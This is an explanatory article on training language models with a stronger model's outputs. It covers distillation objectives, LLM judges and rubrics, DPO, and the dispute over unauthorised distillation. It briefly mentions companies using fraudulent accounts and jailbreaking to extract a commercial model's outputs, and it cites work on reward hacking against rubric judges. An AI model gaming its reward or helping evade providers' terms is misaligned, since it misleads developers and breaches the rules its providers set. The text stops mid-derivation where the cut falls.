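# Training on a Stronger Model's Answers and Rankings: Distillation, LLM Judges and Disputed Teachers

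## What teachers, students and judges do in training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by showing it examples and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. For the first chat assistants, people wrote many of those examples and decided which of two answers was better. Other language models now do much of both jobs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that produces the outputs is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. A language model that scores or ranks answers is called an LLM (large language model) judge. Synthetic data is training data written or labelled by a model rather than a person.

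These practices are common. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), Nathan Lambert says that leading models need synthetic data to reach the frontier. The same practice has led American companies to accuse Chinese ones of taking their models' abilities, a dispute that is hard to judge without knowing where in training another model's work is used.

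### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in trillions of tokens from web pages, code and scientific papers. The result is a base model. Willison (2023) described a language model as "a sentence completion engine", which fits a base model because it continues a question like any other text. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data and checkpoints from every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning. These stages, together with one for long documents, took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the largest reasoning model in the first release.

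Even at this stage, another model can write the text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two recent models, describes a corpus of 2.83 trillion machine-translated tokens in 22 Indian languages. Nvidia used only a small selection of it in its own training. For twelve of the languages, one Google model, Gemma 4, translated each English document, graded its own translation from 0 to 100, and rewrote any that scored below 75. Nvidia acknowledges that a model grading its own translations may favour them.

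Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a base model to answer prompts by training it to reproduce collected examples of good answers token by token. At this stage, the stronger model writes the answers. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.25 million examples, many with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer. Two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of this material, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases used to filter out faulty code. Nvidia divided the work by subject, using Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" at this stage because distillation beats most human writers at scale.

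In preference training, each record holds a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Either a person or a model can judge which answer is better. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. For Olmo 3's chat version, GPT-4.1 ranked some of the answers. For other pairs, the team used no judge and assumed that an answer from a large Qwen model beats one from a tiny Qwen model. According to Lambert, the frontier companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

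A ranker can also be used earlier, to choose fine-tuning data before preference training begins. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, for the chat portion of its fine-tuning data, Nvidia sampled several answers to each prompt from the Chinese model GLM-5 and kept the one that its own reward model (a model that scores answers) rated highest.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The student makes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models trained this way on roughly 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. No program can check a reply to an open-ended chat message, so the team had another model, Qwen3 32B, give each of those replies a score between 0 and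 1. Even in mathematics and science, the checker may be a model. Nvidia used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to verify answers in both when it trained a specialist reasoning model. A stronger model can also write the problems and the tests, but the attempts in this stage have to come from the student.

Generating all this data takes a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, puts the synthetic data work on one supercomputer at about 4.9 million GPU hours. The 56-day run took about 1.4 million, but on faster chips, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

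### A small laboratory and two commercial models

Suppose a small laboratory wants its own assistant but cannot afford pretraining. It downloads an open-weight base model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run. It collects fifty thousand prompts and sends them to a commercial model through a paid API, which lets the laboratory's software submit prompts and receive text. It then fine-tunes the base model on the answers. Next, it has the new model answer some fresh prompts twice each, and asks a second commercial model, from a different company, to pick the better answer in each pair. Finally, it uses those choices for preference training.

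Nobody at the laboratory has written or compared any answers. The commercial model that wrote the answers is the teacher, and the student trains directly on its sentences. In the preference data, the student wrote all the text, and the judge only chose between two answers at a time. Even so, fifty thousand choices made with the same preferences can change the student considerably.

### How imitation became cheap

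The laboratory's recipe dates from the winter of 2022 to 2023. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written and had GPT-3, then a plain base model, invent more in the same style. They ended with about 52,000 instructions and fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. In a side experiment, they had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the answers, which improved the result by 10%, and they called this step a distillation. In March 2023 Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, made distillation their main method. They bought 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500, then spent under $100 fine-tuning the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on them. In a blind comparison, the student model won 90 times and the teacher 89. Five of the student authors judged the answers, and only on single-turn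 requests, so the near-tie falls well short of showing equal ability. The low price is what caught on. The data sets have since grown much larger. Lambert puts Alpaca at around 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025, at around 10 billion.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

The term "distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it for compressing a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to deploy. They trained the small model to match the large model's probabilities for every class, which they called soft targets, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct label. The probabilities for wrong classes are useful because they show which classes the large model treats as similar. Given a picture of a BMW, for example, a good model assigns a tiny probability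 to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot".

Hinton and colleagues tested soft targets, the probabilities a network assigns to each possible answer, on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained on the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one number, its bias term for "3", which was too low. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

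In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, and narrow distillation means matching the teacher's probabilities for them at each position. Nvidia still does this. It trained the smaller of its two Nemotron 3.5 models on a larger sibling's 128 most likely next tokens at every position, across a trillion tokens of text. Today "distillation" is mostly used more broadly, for training on any kind of output from a stronger model. The student usually gets only the finished text, which shows the token the teacher produced at each position but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

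The laboratory in the example can only do broad distillation. Lambert wrote in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in February 2026, that commercial APIs do not expose the information the narrow method needs. The standard form of the narrow method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. These are two reasons why narrow distillation mostly happens between models owned by the same company, while distillation between companies is usually broad.

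Public argument tends to lose this distinction. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, it called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the statement Interconnects quotes, then said that competitors can use it for illicit purposes. Both claims can be true, but "distillation" now covers Nvidia shrinking its own model, a university training on an open-weight model's answers, the small laboratory with its two API accounts, and a company running thousands of fraudulent accounts. It can even cover judging, since Anthropic's list of illicit uses included grading tasks in which Claude worked as a reward model. In a later Interconnects essay, *The distillation panic*, Lambert argued that the phrase "distillation attack" would taint an industry-standard technique, and that "jailbreaking" or "abuse" would better describe what the accused companies did.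 A bill was already out of committee in Congress, and he feared rules that would affect academics and small developers.

Lambert has a stake in this because he helped build Olmo 3, which was itself trained on the outputs of closed models, but he is right about the word. "Distillation" names a technique, and whether it is permitted depends on whose model is used and on what terms they offered it. "Unauthorised distillation" is at least specific about the complaint, which is that the distillation breaks the teacher's terms of use.

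### Quality, provenance and permission

Someone might object to the small laboratory's assistant because the data is bad, because nobody can tell where it came from, or because the laboratory had no right to it. Each objection requires different evidence.

The quality of training data depends on what it does to the student. Correctness is part of this. In *Self-Instruct*, an author checked 200 of GPT-3's generated examples and found only 54% valid in every part, and Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. But correct answers from a strong teacher can also do harm. Ettinger and colleagues took a partly trained Olmo model that averaged 70.3 on their benchmarks and fine-tuned it on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. The student's average fell to 64.5. They suspect that the answers were weaker than the data the student had already trained on. When they instead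 paired each of the same answers with a much worse one from the tiny Qwen model and used the pairs for preference training, the average rose to 72.9. So the laboratory has to train a student on its fifty thousand answers and measure the result to find out how good they are, because reading them or looking up the teacher's test scores is not enough. The judge needs a separate test, because a judge that favors long answers will produce a long-winded student however good the teacher was.

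The laboratory can tell from its invoices which services it paid, but not which models produced the text that went into the open-weight base model, or whether the commercial teacher was itself trained on another company's outputs. Each link in such a chain makes provenance harder to establish, or even to define. Lambert describes a GPT model writing data for a small tool that converts PDFs to text. The tool then produces a large body of text, which is used to train a new model. He asks, "Is this final model distilled from GPT?" but doesn't answer. Outsiders don't even have the invoices. They also can't rely on the assistant to name its teacher, because careful developers filter out training examples in which the answer mentions other developers or claims to be another model, as the Olmo 3 team did.

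Whether the laboratory has permission to train this way depends on the terms it accepted from the teacher's seller and the judge's seller, and on the base model's licence. According to Lambert, commercial API terms generally forbid using the service to build competing language models, though companies have seldom enforced this. In 2023, Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA's licence required it and partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. One seller might allow what the laboratory did while the other does not, so the laboratory could have permission to use the fine-tuning data but not the rankings, or the reverse.

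Permission to use training data is separate from the data's quality. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia started with a public set of more than 97,000 research sessions generated by an OpenAI open-weight model and removed every session whose sources weren't cleared for commercial use, which left about 21,700. The same teacher generated all of the sessions, and those Nvidia removed may have been as good as those it kept.

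## Training a student on a stronger model's answers

The usefulness of the small laboratory's fifty thousand answers depends on which prompts the laboratory sends, which answers it keeps, and what the student copies from each answer. Researchers have measured the effects of these choices one at a time, and two common practices, discarding wrong answers and using the strongest teacher, did worse than expected.

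### From prompts to a trained student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on data sets of reasoning traces. In each experiment, they changed a single step in building the data, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and scored the resulting model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, did the same for agents, models that carry out a task by running commands on a computer, in more than 100 experiments with 10,000 examples each.

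The first step is choosing the prompts, which mattered more than any other step in the agent study. Raoof and colleagues had one teacher, GLM-4.7, work through tasks from 95 sources. The student solved 32% of a sample from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, after training on the top-ranked source, and none after training on the bottom-ranked one. Having a model rewrite the tasks to make them harder did not reliably improve results.

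The teacher then answers the prompts. Asking it the same question many times is an easy way to get more data, because its written reasoning differs each time. Guha and colleagues could enlarge a source at least sixteenfold this way, and the extra data raised the student's scores significantly.

The next step is filtering. In rejection sampling, the developer draws several answers to each prompt and discards those that fail a check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a set of code tests. DeepSeek did this for the students of its R1 model, keeping only correct answers and dropping traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. However, Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of checking and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. One possible reason is that teachers fail most often on hard questions, so removing wrong answers also removes the hardest material.

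Filtering the questions worked better. Raoof and colleagues kept the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote its longest responses, taking length as a sign of difficulty, and the student averaged 17.4, compared with 14.1 under random selection. But keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, at 16.0, so difficulty can explain only part of the gain, and some of it may be noise.

Removing duplicates stops a few repeated questions from dominating the training set. Decontamination, which removes questions that closely resemble benchmark items, stops the student from scoring well from memory. Guha and colleagues decontaminated their data and also left four benchmarks untouched until their experiments were over.

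The student trained on the final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 38%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the agent data set, which had 100,000 examples, averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks, 3.9 points above the best earlier model trained on open data.

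### Three training objectives

Training needs an objective, a number that falls as the student gets closer to what the developer wants. Distillation has three common ones.

The oldest is logit distillation, the narrow kind that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described. At each position in a text, a model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Write $u_v$ for the teacher's logit and $z_v$ for the student's. Both models turn logits into probabilities, $p_v$ for the teacher and $q_v$ for the student:

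$$p_v = \frac{e^{u_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{u_w/\tau}}, \qquad q_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

The sums run over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 in their experiment on handwritten digits. The student then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match:

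$$L_{\text{logit}} = \tau^2 \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the training signal by a factor of about $\tau^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between this loss and any ordinary loss on correct labels. For a language model, the developer sums the loss over all positions in the text.

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the text the teacher wrote. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that answer under the student:

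$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds a lot to the loss when this probability is low and almost nothing when it is close to 1.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it. Call the student's answer $\hat y$. The loss is

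$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim q} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[\log q(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) - \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim q}$ means the average over answers sampled from the student, and $p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$ is the teacher's probability for the token the student chose, given the same preceding text. This is the reverse KL divergence: it averages over the student's tokens, whereas logit distillation weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities. With its sign flipped, the bracket becomes a reward for each token. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative otherwise.

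### A three-token example

Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into a" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The student gives "shoe" a probability of 0.40, and the teacher happens to write "cup". In the table, a push is the target probability minus the student's probability. It determines how strongly a training step at temperature 1 raises or lowers that token's logit.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from one sampled "cup" | Push from the full distribution | Reward if the student writes it |
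|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.34 |
| mug | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.18 | +1.03 |
| shoe | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −3.00 |

Fine-tuning on the single word "cup" lowers the student's probability for "mug" as well as "shoe", even though the teacher gives "mug" 28% and the student already gives it less. Training on the teacher's full distribution raises the probability of "mug". If the teacher continued the same sentence thousands of times, it would write "mug" that often, and the average update from those samples would equal the update from the full distribution. In a real data set, though, a long passage usually occurs once, so the student is trained on one continuation and learns nothing about the alternatives.

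On-policy distillation corrects what the student itself tends to write. Whenever the student writes "shoe", it gets a reward of −3.00, the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's (0.02/0.40). The reverse KL here is about 0.93. A student that always wrote "cup" would lower it to 0.36 despite never writing "mug", but its loss under logit distillation would be infinite. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that reverse KL penalises a student for placing probability where the teacher does not, but not for dropping alternatives that the teacher covers. A student with enough capacity can still match the teacher exactly, while one that is too small will tend to settle on a few of the continuations the teacher rates most likely.

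### What an ordinary API allows

An ordinary API supplies the text needed for fine-tuning, but the provider can withhold the most useful part, the reasoning traces. According to Interconnects, OpenAI's API does not show them by default and Google stopped showing Gemini's, so a student can copy only the final answers.

The other two objectives need the teacher's token probabilities, which commercial APIs do not expose, though a few at each position can be enough. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that a shortened version of logit distillation compares the two models on the teacher's most likely tokens, while a shortened reverse KL uses the student's. An API that returned a few top probabilities with the text it generates would therefore allow a rough form of logit distillation, but on-policy distillation would still need a way to submit the student's text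 for scoring.

The simplest on-policy version needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the most common implementation. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) instead used probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher can compute either. The teacher and student used to have to split text into tokens the same way, but *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families.

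For anything finer than text and grades on whole answers, the small laboratory therefore needs an open-weight teacher.

### The students of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models along with R1. It made them by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's answers.

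| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every benchmark, by more than 25 points on AIME. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on contest mathematics but 16 points lower on both science and programming. Training on R1's traces had taught it to work through mathematics problems at length, but had not made it a better model overall.

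The comparison with reinforcement learning leaves out the cost of training R1, which a company without a teacher would have to pay. It also tests only one recipe on one mid-sized model, and DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Still, the result settles the choice in favor of distillation for someone who wants a good small model and already has a strong teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

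### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's traces learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. One early mistake can lead to a situation that never came up in training, where the student makes more mistakes and drifts further from anything it has seen. The problem gets worse as answers get longer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, compares fine-tuning on traces to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, where the practice is relevant but the only feedback is the result of the game, and on-policy distillation to having every move graded.

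The company illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt. A small Qwen model treated the question as pure arithmetic, and a much larger Qwen model scored its attempt. The larger model gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer was predictable from the preceding reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer would have shown that the attempt failed, but not where the reasoning went wrong.

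On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, which started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. In its own replication, the company first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts data, after which the model scored 60%. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach that score, and 9 to 30 times the compute. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and the company ran the experiment on its own commercial training service. The Qwen result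 is better evidence because it compares two measured runs, but neither comparison counts the compute used to train the teacher.

A teacher can also help a student recover skills it lost in earlier training. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on the company's internal documents, mixed with some general chat, and the assistant's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, raised the score to 83%. The assistant kept its new knowledge and answered slightly more questions about the documents than it had before distillation.

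By 2026 on-policy distillation had spread to other uses. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to an open training framework. In a first test with no reward for solving the tasks, the student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several specialist teachers and a rule that sends each question to the teacher for its subject.

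*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, however, that the student's text determines where the teacher gives scores, so developers need to check how reliable the scores are on that text. A teacher that solves a problem well from the beginning may give poor guidance partway through a student's muddled attempt. The teacher can also only reward good steps that the student produces, and a student that lacks the relevant knowledge may never produce the right tokens. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text before using on-policy distillation.

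### Style without ability

The best-known warning about distillation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), predates all of these results. The researchers trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but benchmark results were much less favorable. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score fell from 17 to 10 after training on these conversations, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

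The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training on imitation data and 81% of the time after 150 million tokens of it. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The students almost always sounded authoritative too. Raters without specialist knowledge took confident, well-organised answers to be correct, and GPT-4 showed much the same pattern as a judge.

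Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could not cheaply close the gap and that open developers should build better base models. Since then, models trained on R1's answers have made large gains on problems with checkable answers, where style does not raise the score. This overturns the broadest reading of the 2023 paper more than its findings, which already included gains from concentrated data. In that study, 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 22 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 27. DeepSeek's data was also concentrated, with about three quarters of the samples in mathematics and code. But it was far larger, at more than 4 billion tokens, and showed the working as well as the answer. The students were also newer and stronger base models. Because all of this changed at once, it is hard to say how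 much each change contributed.

There is now some direct evidence that students learn more than phrasing from a teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined distilled models' answers to test questions and compared how likely each sentence was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. On average, more than 70% of the sentences were either much more likely under the teacher than under the original student, or were sentences that both could already produce and that distillation had made more likely. In one distilled model, the first kind was more common in the opening steps of correct answers, which suggests that students apply the teacher's approach to new problems, though this is only a correlation. In two smaller models, the second kind was more common in wrong answers, so training on a teacher's traces can also strengthen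 a student's bad habits.

### Choosing a teacher

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek R1, although R1 scored higher on the benchmarks they cared about. Raoof and colleagues also found that the best-scoring model need not be the best teacher for agents. The partly trained Olmo model described earlier got worse after fine-tuning on answers from a model that scored well above it.

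Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this most systematically in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the team fine-tuned five base models separately on each teacher's traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for five of the teachers and three of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
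|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |

The highest-scoring teacher, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, was not the best for any of the five students. R1 was nearly the best teacher for the 14-billion-parameter student but fell well behind the much smaller Qwen-3-8B for the 3-billion-parameter one, which fits the idea that a teacher can be too far ahead of its student. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B seems to have had a different problem, since it did badly with every student, including the strongest. Yang and colleagues suspect that its way of reasoning was too unfamiliar for the students to learn. Four of the five students were Qwen models, which might have favoured Qwen teachers, but GPT-OSS did just as badly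 with the Llama student.

Familiarity alone is not enough either, because a student learns little from text it could have written. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that, in on-policy training, the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking and the teacher must offer something the student has not learned. A higher-scoring teacher does not necessarily offer anything new. For some students, teachers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family were practically indistinguishable.

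The best teacher can also change with the stage of training. Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that its small models learned more in pretraining from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but benefited in post-training from the more capable Medium 3.1. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that in pretraining, even a teacher that is smaller than the student or trained on less text can improve it.

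Developers would like to know which teacher suits a student without training on all of them. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a score that combines the variety of a teacher's data with its fit to the student. Choosing by that score improved students by 7% on one mathematics benchmark and 2% on another, compared with choosing the best-performing teacher. Yang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the rank-surprisal ratio:

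$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \text{rank}(y_t)}{\sum_t -\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The rank of a token is its place in the student's ordering of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The denominator is the surprisal, which fine-tuning minimises. A low ratio means that the student gives the teacher's tokens low probability but still ranks them near the top. For the Qwen-2.5-7B student, traces from Qwen-3-8B had a ratio of 2.89 and led to a score of 52.0, while traces from a smaller GPT-OSS model had a ratio of 3.83 and led to a score of 42.7. Across all five students, the ratio's rank correlation with the final scores averaged 0.86.

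These tests covered mathematics and students of at most 14 billion parameters, so the measure may not carry over to chat or to larger models. The measure uses the student's probabilities, not the teacher's, so the small laboratory can buy a small batch of answers from each commercial model and compare the batches before paying for fifty thousand answers.

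## Ranking answers with a stronger model

After fine-tuning, the small laboratory paid for a second commercial model's verdicts on its student's answers. Developers call training on people's verdicts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on a model's verdicts reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that people would prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, which is what the developer wants, with the probability that a model would. The rest of the training can stay the same, so the result depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training responds to the differences.

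### Scores, choices and rubrics

Suppose a parent has asked for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a seven-year-old could follow. The simplest judge prompt asks for a single score:

> Read the question and the answer below. Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for how easily a seven-year-old could follow it. Reply with the number only.

Whole-number scores are coarse, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaged the numbers from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge's probability is split evenly between 7 and 8, the score is 7.5.

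A pairwise prompt shows the judge both answers, so it doesn't have to hold a scale steady across thousands of separate ratings:

> Read the question and the two answers below. Which answer would explain the idea better to a seven-year-old? Reply with 1 or 2.

Lee and colleagues again used the judge's probabilities for the two replies, which gave a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. The order of the answers can sway a judge, especially a small one, so they asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Asking the judge to reason first raised its agreement with human raters on summaries only from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to a more detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

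A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria:

> Reply yes or no to each statement. (a) The answer says that air scatters blue light more than red light. (b) It says that sunlight is a mixture of colours. (c) It uses an example a seven-year-old would know. (d) It says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to combine the replies. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge replied yes and 0 if it replied no:

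$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. For example, the four statements could have weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4. An answer that mentions the mixture of colours, uses a good example, leaves out scattering and avoids the mistake about the sea would then get (3 + 2 + 4)/14, or about 0.64. A blank answer would still get about 0.29 for avoiding the mistake, so the choice of weights needs some care.

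### From verdicts to a reward

Verdicts on particular pairs say nothing directly about new answers. A developer can generalise from them by training a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

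The left side is the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the judge's recorded verdicts. If the judge chose $y_c$ over $y_r$, the loss for that pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. With a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4, the loss is the sum of the losses for the two possible orders, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. The trained reward model then scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, without the judge.

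In this arrangement, the reward model goes stale because it learned from answers the student wrote before reinforcement learning began, and the student's writing changes during training. A developer can keep collecting verdicts and retraining the reward model, which is slow, or let the judge score every attempt live, which requires running it throughout training. When Lee and colleagues compared a live judge with a reward model trained on the same small judge's verdicts, human raters preferred the summaries from the live judge's student 60% of the time.

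Current systems often have the student write a group of answers to each prompt, then compare each answer's score with the group's average. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 raise the probability of the first answer, lower that of the last, and leave the middle two unchanged. If every answer gets the same score, the group provides no signal, so a judge that gives everything a 7 is useless as a reward during training, even if each score is reasonable. Ettinger and colleagues discard groups with identical scores when training Olmo 3.

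### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the student on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the student tries to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of itself from before preference training. Let $q$ be the student's probability for a whole answer, $q_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away. The student that makes the best trade-off satisfies

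$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, q_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

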